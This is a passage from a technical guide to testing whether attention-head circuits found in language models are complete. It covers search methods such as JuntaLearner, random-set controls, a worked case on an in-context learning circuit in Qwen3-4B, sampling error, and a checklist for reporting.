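Testers rarely know which units to hold, so the method draws many sets of units to replace, each with a random choice of witnesses among the units downstream, and averages the effects. On the Mary-and-John task, this reversed the order of the two groups:

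| | Name movers | Backup name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Effect with nothing held | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Effect averaged over witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

Witnesses mainly correct the scores of primary units, so they help when a ranking places those units too low. They don't help with copies that always run. In the six-unit toy model, B is on whether or not A is. Using B as a witness means holding it at its original value, which leaves it on, so removing A still has no effect. Only removing A and B together shows that the pair contributes 4, so the method also needs to test sets of units.

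### Learning which sets matter

Trying every set is impossible in a real model. JuntaLearner, the search that Vaidyanathan and colleagues built, gives every head a trainable number that controls how often it is drawn, and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw several sets of k heads by adding random noise to the numbers and taking the k largest.
2. Replace each set's outputs with values from another prompt, holding any chosen witnesses still.
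3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Adjust the numbers so that sets that cause larger falls become more likely.

The set size k shrinks during training, from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and 1 for GPT-2 small. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are off together, while small sets help distinguish the heads within a good set. The final ranking adds up how strongly each head was favoured across the whole run, with a cap so that no single step dominates.

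Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings on fifteen model-task pairs using the circuit recognition score, which gives more weight to small circuits. The removal column measures how much of the behaviour disappears when the top-ranked heads are removed, and the specificity column subtracts the average damage to other tasks.

| Ranking | Removal | Recovery | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
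| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single removal, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Edge attribution patching, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The tuned version of JuntaLearner uses whichever setting scored best on each task and measure, which explains part of its lead. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner scores about the same as ranking heads by removing them one at a time, the kind of ranking that put a backup head at rank 128. These scores therefore give little evidence that JuntaLearner finds more of the units such rankings miss.

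The witnesses don't explain its performance either, because none of the three standard settings holds any of them fixed. Holding every eligible witness fixed lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. One likely reason is that every unit can respond freely during evaluation, which puts a ranking trained as if backups couldn't respond at a disadvantage. Training with shrinking sets helped on all three models, compared with drawing single heads throughout.

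### Choosing a search

| | Ranking by growth | JuntaLearner |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | a set of primary units | a score for the behaviour and paired prompts |
| Computation | two runs per candidate, no gradients | a fixed number of training steps with gradients |
| Time on Llama-3.1-8B | 6 minutes with 48 prompts | 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task |
| Likely to miss | backups that cover for each other | groups too large or too rare to be drawn together |

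The times come from different set-ups, so they show only that both searches are feasible. The compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't grow with the number of candidates. In the same study, it was four to seven times as fast as exact single removal on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, but two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

After a failed removal test, ranking by growth is usually the better first choice, because the tester already has a primary set. Its main weakness appears if the toy model has a second copy of A, called B₂. With A off, removing only B or only B₂ doesn't change performance because the other is still on, so both have a growth of 0. Restoring each candidate alone is worth trying as well, because it gives 4 for either unit and so finds both.

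Neither search can find a unit that isn't among its candidates, and the main experiments for both covered only attention heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured compensation across all of GPT-2 XL after ten heads were removed. Changes in the other heads and the feed-forward layers supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. The analysis counts the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's activity, as a separate source. If a gap persists after a search over heads, the next step is to search the feed-forward layers.

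Co-activation takes little compute to measure and can suggest candidate units, but confirming them requires a removal test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) grouped heads that were active together and compared the damage from removing each group with the damage from removing random heads. In two ordinary models, removing the groups did more damage. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the grouping was statistically significant, but removing the group improved the model's predictions.

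### Testing the enlarged set

Adding units to the kept set produces a new explanation, which the tester has to evaluate on prompts that weren't used to choose those units. Gong and colleagues did this for their eight other models, using 32 sequences to identify the primary heads, 16 to choose the additional heads and 64 to measure the result.

The tester also has to choose how many units to add. Gong and colleagues added eight heads to the Mary-and-John circuit, the same as the number of documented backups, but a new circuit has no such count. The tester should choose the number using the search sample or a second sample, and fix it before using the last sample.

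On the final sample, the tester measures F(M), F(empty) and the enlarged set's score, then restores the remaining units in their original order. Keeping that order makes the new curve comparable with the old one. The tolerance should also stay the same.

The search chose the new units to repair the response to removing K, the group that exposed the first gap, so K is the easiest group to pass on. The tester should therefore also remove parts of K, K together with the new units, and groups the search never used. If the toy explanation gains B but still lacks B₂, removing A leaves no gap, but removing A and B lowers the kept set's score by 4 and doesn't change the whole model's.

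That gap supplies the primary set for another search. With A and B both off, B₂ has a growth of 4. The tester can reuse the single-removal measurements from the first round, which saves about half of the computation. The second search's result again needs fresh prompts, because the tester has now used the previous final sample to choose a unit.

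## Controls and fresh data, with a worked case

A kept set that recovers 60% of a model's performance may be a good explanation, or it may be no better than any other set of that size. The recovered share alone doesn't show which, because its zero point is the model's performance with every unit replaced, rather than its performance with a badly chosen set kept. Testers therefore also need to run random sets of the same size through the same test, and to use prompts that weren't used to choose the units.

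### Random sets

A fair random set has as many units in each layer as the kept set. Heads near the end of a language model write directly to its output, while early heads can act only through later ones. A random set drawn from the whole model would therefore differ from the kept set in depth as well as in which units it contains.

If b of R random sets score at least as well as the kept set, the probability that a random choice does this well is estimated as

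$$p = \frac{b + 1}{R + 1}$$

With ten random sets, p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, so a claim at the usual 5% level needs at least 19. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of the 75 circuits they found in Pythia models with 100 random sets, and every circuit beat all 100. But they drew the random connections from anywhere in the model. In the largest model, a circuit contains about 3% of the connections, and a random 3% probably includes few unbroken paths from input to output, so it is easy to beat.

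Units restored after the cut-off also need to be compared with randomly chosen units, because adding a large batch tends to raise performance whatever it contains. A random half of the remaining units has a 50% chance of including any particular unit missing from the kept set. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compared small circuits with random ones of increasing size. Its circuit for the Mary-and-John task, with 0.4% of the model's units, did better than 80% of random circuits until the random circuits contained more than about 60% of the model.

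*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) suggests that if a behaviour depends on one particular circuit, a large random set should perform as well as that circuit only when it contains the whole circuit. A random set of 130 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads includes all 26 heads of the published Mary-and-John circuit only about 5% of the time. In the paper's tests, that circuit did significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model.

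To check the effect of adding lower-ranked units, the tester restores the next batch in rank order, then returns to the original kept set and restores a random batch of the same size from the same layers. If the ranked batch helps much more, the cut-off probably came too early. If both help equally, the ranking below the cut-off is not very informative, and the rise may come from many small contributions or from more normal inputs to the kept units. The kept set is incomplete in both cases because restoring more units improved performance, and the random comparison only helps explain why.

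Bayat Makou and colleagues made a similar comparison by adding connections to their universal core, the connections that ACDC kept for every group of words. Adding the connections found for only one group raised accuracy by 0.12 to 0.76, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 0.01 to 0.03.

### A circuit for learning from examples

A recent preprint by Gao and Gao uses most of these controls. Its prompts list short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. The main model is Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads.

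The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, measured in nats (natural-log units). A margin of 0.55 nats means the right label is 1.7 times as likely as the wrong one. Gao and Gao named 67 heads by their roles. The largest groups are readers, which copy the labels of examples in the same class as the new sentence, and brakes, which push against the most recent label. Searches for missing heads added 12 more, for a total of 79.

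The test kept these 79 heads and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the label. The replacements came from other prompts with the same pair of labels.

| | "foo" and "bar" | "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model's margin | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Change with only the 79 heads kept | −0.28 | −0.47 |
| Change with a random set of similar size | −0.65 | −0.98 |
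| Change with no heads kept | −0.69 | −0.95 |
| Recovered share, 79 heads | 59% | 51% |
| Recovered share, random set | 6% | −3% |

For "foo" and "bar", the margin is 0.55 − 0.28 = 0.27 with the 79 heads and 0.55 − 0.69 = −0.14 with none. The recovered share is then

$$\frac{0.27 - (-0.14)}{0.55 - (-0.14)} = \frac{0.41}{0.69} \approx 0.59$$

Gao and Gao say the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label. The recovered share is about 60% for "foo" and "bar" but not for "quil" and "zorp". Dividing the remaining margin by the whole model's margin instead gives 49% and 59%, so neither calculation gives about 60% for both.

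The 60% figure is also imprecise. Resampling the prompts gives a 95% interval of −0.50 to −0.09 for the change of −0.28. If we treat the 0.69 as exact, the corresponding interval for the recovered share is 28% to 87%. The random set's 6% is well below that range, so the named heads clearly do better than a random choice.

The random set also exposed a bad choice of replacement. When Gao and Gao used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, the named heads, a random set and no heads gave results within 0.1 nats of each other. Without the random set, they might have concluded that the named heads were useless, when the test couldn't distinguish good sets from bad ones.

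They found another mistake in how they chose donor prompts. Their first version used the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with the other pair of labels, so the replaced heads could still carry information about the new sentence's class. With these donors, the 79 heads appeared to beat the whole model by 0.49 nats instead of falling 0.28 short. An appendix still reports +0.46 for a 91-head version of the circuit, which probably predates the correction.

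### From 79 heads to 189

Gao and Gao found a larger circuit when they used labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". They separated the part of the margin that follows the examples from the part that follows the words' meanings. Keeping only the named heads lost 2.16 of the 2.86 nats in the first part, so a set that had worked fairly well for arbitrary labels was far from complete for meaningful ones.

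Removing other heads one at a time on the new prompts found 110 more that mattered. Of these, 37 were in the last eight layers, where the search with arbitrary labels had found no missing heads. Gao and Gao had predicted that this search would find at most ten.

With all 189 heads, they report +0.89 for "foo" and "bar" and +1.26 for "quil" and "zorp". Later sections give these numbers as differences from the intact model, although the section that introduces them doesn't make clear whether they are margins or changes. The circuit's margins are therefore 0.55 + 0.89 = 1.44 and 1.14 + 1.26 = 2.40. The recovered shares are about 2.3 in both cases, a large overshoot. Random sets of the same size lowered the margin by 0.64 and 0.98.

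Gao and Gao call the circuit complete "within the layers where the mechanism lives", based on removing the leftover heads from one group of layers at a time. For "foo" and "bar", the margin rose by 0.40 when they removed the leftover heads in layers 20–27 and by 0.35 when they removed those in layers 28–35, but fell by 0.07 for layers 0–19. The leftover heads in each of the two later groups therefore lower the margin on balance.

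Restoring the other 963 heads lowers the margin by 0.89, so they also affect the answer, and the set is still incomplete by the standard used for addition tests. The results support only the narrower claim that the set contains most of what helps the model give the right label.

Testing groups of layers separately can also miss joint effects. With the 79-head circuit, removing the leftover heads from each of the three groups in turn changed the margin by −0.16, −0.07 and +0.09, a total of −0.14. Removing them all at once lowered it by 0.28 with donor values and by 0.22 with averages. Some of the drop seems to appear only when several groups are missing, although noise may explain part of the difference.

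The test also covers only part of the model's computation. It replaced heads only at the last position, so the model read the examples and stored each sentence's class alongside its label as usual. Gao and Gao say the test therefore supports their account of how the model retrieves a label, and they rely on other experiments for how it stores one.

#### Fresh prompts

A search over many units will find some that look important by chance. When Gao and Gao searched layers 20–27, they tested 223 heads that weren't yet in the circuit. Even if none of them mattered, about six would have 95% intervals entirely below zero. They also required an effect of at least 0.03 nats, and eight heads qualified. Removing four of the eight together on new prompts lowered the margin by 0.12 to 0.25, while removing random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.03.

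They checked the readers and brakes in the same way, choosing the heads on one sample of prompts and removing them on another:

| Heads removed | Change in margin | Change with random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers in Qwen3-4B | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes in Qwen3-4B | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers in Llama-3.2-3B | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes in Llama-3.2-3B | +1.90 | +0.12 |

All four effects are much larger than those of the random heads. They were measured on prompts with twelve examples, and with six the Llama readers had no detectable effect. The new prompts came from the same pools of sentences as the old ones, so the results show that the selection wasn't a fluke of one sample, but not that it would hold for other kinds of sentence.

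Gao and Gao describe these checks as a second sense of completeness. The checks don't involve rerunning the whole circuit by itself, so they are better evidence that the named heads matter than that nothing is missing from the circuit.

#### Minimality

Gao and Gao concede that their circuit isn't minimal in the usual sense. No single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model, and removing any one head lowers the margin by at most 0.14. They also didn't run the weaker test that Wang and colleagues used, which counts a head as necessary if it matters once certain others are removed.

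They explain the large number of heads by each head's small output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. This rules out a circuit with one decisive head, but it doesn't show that the model needs close to 189.

### Sampling error at the cut-off

A ranking computed from a finite sample can put the wrong units in the kept set. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) presents tests of whether the observed top K features are the true top K. The test of the set compares every feature inside it with every feature outside, and the set passes only if every comparison is statistically significant. The order within the set doesn't matter, which suits a completeness test.

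Suppose unit i is just above the cut-off and unit j is just below it. Their average scores are φᵢ and φⱼ, and single measurements vary around these averages with standard deviations σᵢ and σⱼ. The number of measurements needed to separate the two units is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z}{\varphi_i - \varphi_j}\right)^2 (\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2)$$

where z is 1.96 for an error rate of 5%. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.28 and both standard deviations are 0.5, this gives about 4,800 measurements per unit. If the lower score is 0.20 instead, about 190 are enough. The units nearest the cut-off are therefore the hardest to place.

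The formula assumes that the two scores are independent. Scores from the same prompts usually aren't, so the tester should take the difference between the two heads' scores on each prompt and use the variance of that difference in place of σᵢ² + σⱼ².

Goldwasser and Hooker applied their tests to classifiers of tabular data, using Shapley values estimated from random subsets of features. In a data set on German borrowers, they couldn't confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs at the 5% level. More computation can reduce this kind of error for a single input, but reducing it for a ranking averaged over prompts takes more prompts.

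A tester who can't determine the order of the units near the cut-off can run the addition test twice, once with all the doubtful units in the kept set and once with none of them. If both runs lead to the same conclusion, the uncertainty doesn't affect it. If they lead to different conclusions, the tester should report both results.

### Different circuits for one behaviour

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes how small errors in scores can produce different circuits. Most discovery methods score the connections on each input, average the scores over a sample and apply a cut-off. The scores vary between inputs even when the method measures every effect exactly, and the cut-off turns small changes in the averages into a different list of connections.

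The discovery method also affects how much the circuits vary. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compared circuits from four samples of the same data and found that a new gradient method, CEAP, was at least as consistent as a standard one. The paper also concludes that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, and searches for each template's circuit separately.

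However, two circuits can have different connections and still implement the same mechanism. To separate differences in connections from differences in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their copying task the same and changed only how common the words were. They used five conditions, four frequency groups and a mixture, and drew three samples from each. Repeating this in five models produced the 75 circuits. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either.

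| Pythia model | Overlap, same frequency group | Overlap, different groups | Accuracy on another sample ÷ accuracy on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.990 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.998 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.999 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.004 |
| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two equal-sized circuits with an overlap of 0.39 share only about 56% of their connections. Yet a circuit found on one sample was just as accurate on another sample from the same frequency group. Changing the group lowered the overlap only slightly more than drawing a new sample did. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases, so very different circuits can pass the same test of necessity.

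Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits are different versions of one mechanism. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in the four larger models. They also trained ten small models to switch between copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check that the rules used different components. When the researchers searched for circuits in those six, the connections found for only one rule did not help with the other, so the method can detect separate mechanisms when they exist.

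Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because circuits that succeed equally often may fail on different prompts. In the four larger models, the two circuits in a pair were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of prompts. That is about what we would expect if their errors were unrelated, since two independent circuits with 88% accuracy would match on 79% of prompts, and two with 96% accuracy would match on 92%.

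The circuits also transferred better from rarer words to common ones than the reverse. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because the circuits for rare words contain more connections. A circuit found on common words can lack connections that rarer words need, and a completeness test on common words alone would not detect that they are missing.

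### What this means for a claim of completeness

If two different sets of units both recover the behaviour, that evidence doesn't establish that either set is complete. Each may omit units that the other uses, just as either input to an OR gate can turn on the output without the other. A flat addition curve supports a claim about one set, on one kind of input, with one replacement and one score, but it doesn't show that the set is unique.

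Running the selection several times helps, but how to combine the results depends on the purpose. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. This removes much of the noise, but it can also remove backups. Suppose each run keeps exactly one of two identical units, chosen with equal probability. After three runs, a majority vote always keeps only one. The union of the three runs has a 75% chance of containing both, so it is a better starting point for a removal test.

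A report of a completeness test should state:

- the behaviour, the kind of input and the main score;
- which units the test could replace, and at which positions in the input;
- how the ranking was made, the cut-off, and how many units near it could belong on either side;
- the replacement, including how donors were matched to prompts;
- F(M), F(S) and F(empty) as raw numbers, so that readers can calculate the recovered share;
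- the tolerance, and whether it was fixed before the test;
- the largest rise and the largest fall after the cut-off, with their ranks and intervals over prompts;
- the results for random sets matched by size and layer, and the number of such sets;
- which groups of units the removal tests switched off, and the largest gap they found;
- which prompts were used for selection and which for testing, and how the two samples differ;
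- how much the kept set changes when the selection is repeated, and how well each version works on the others' inputs.
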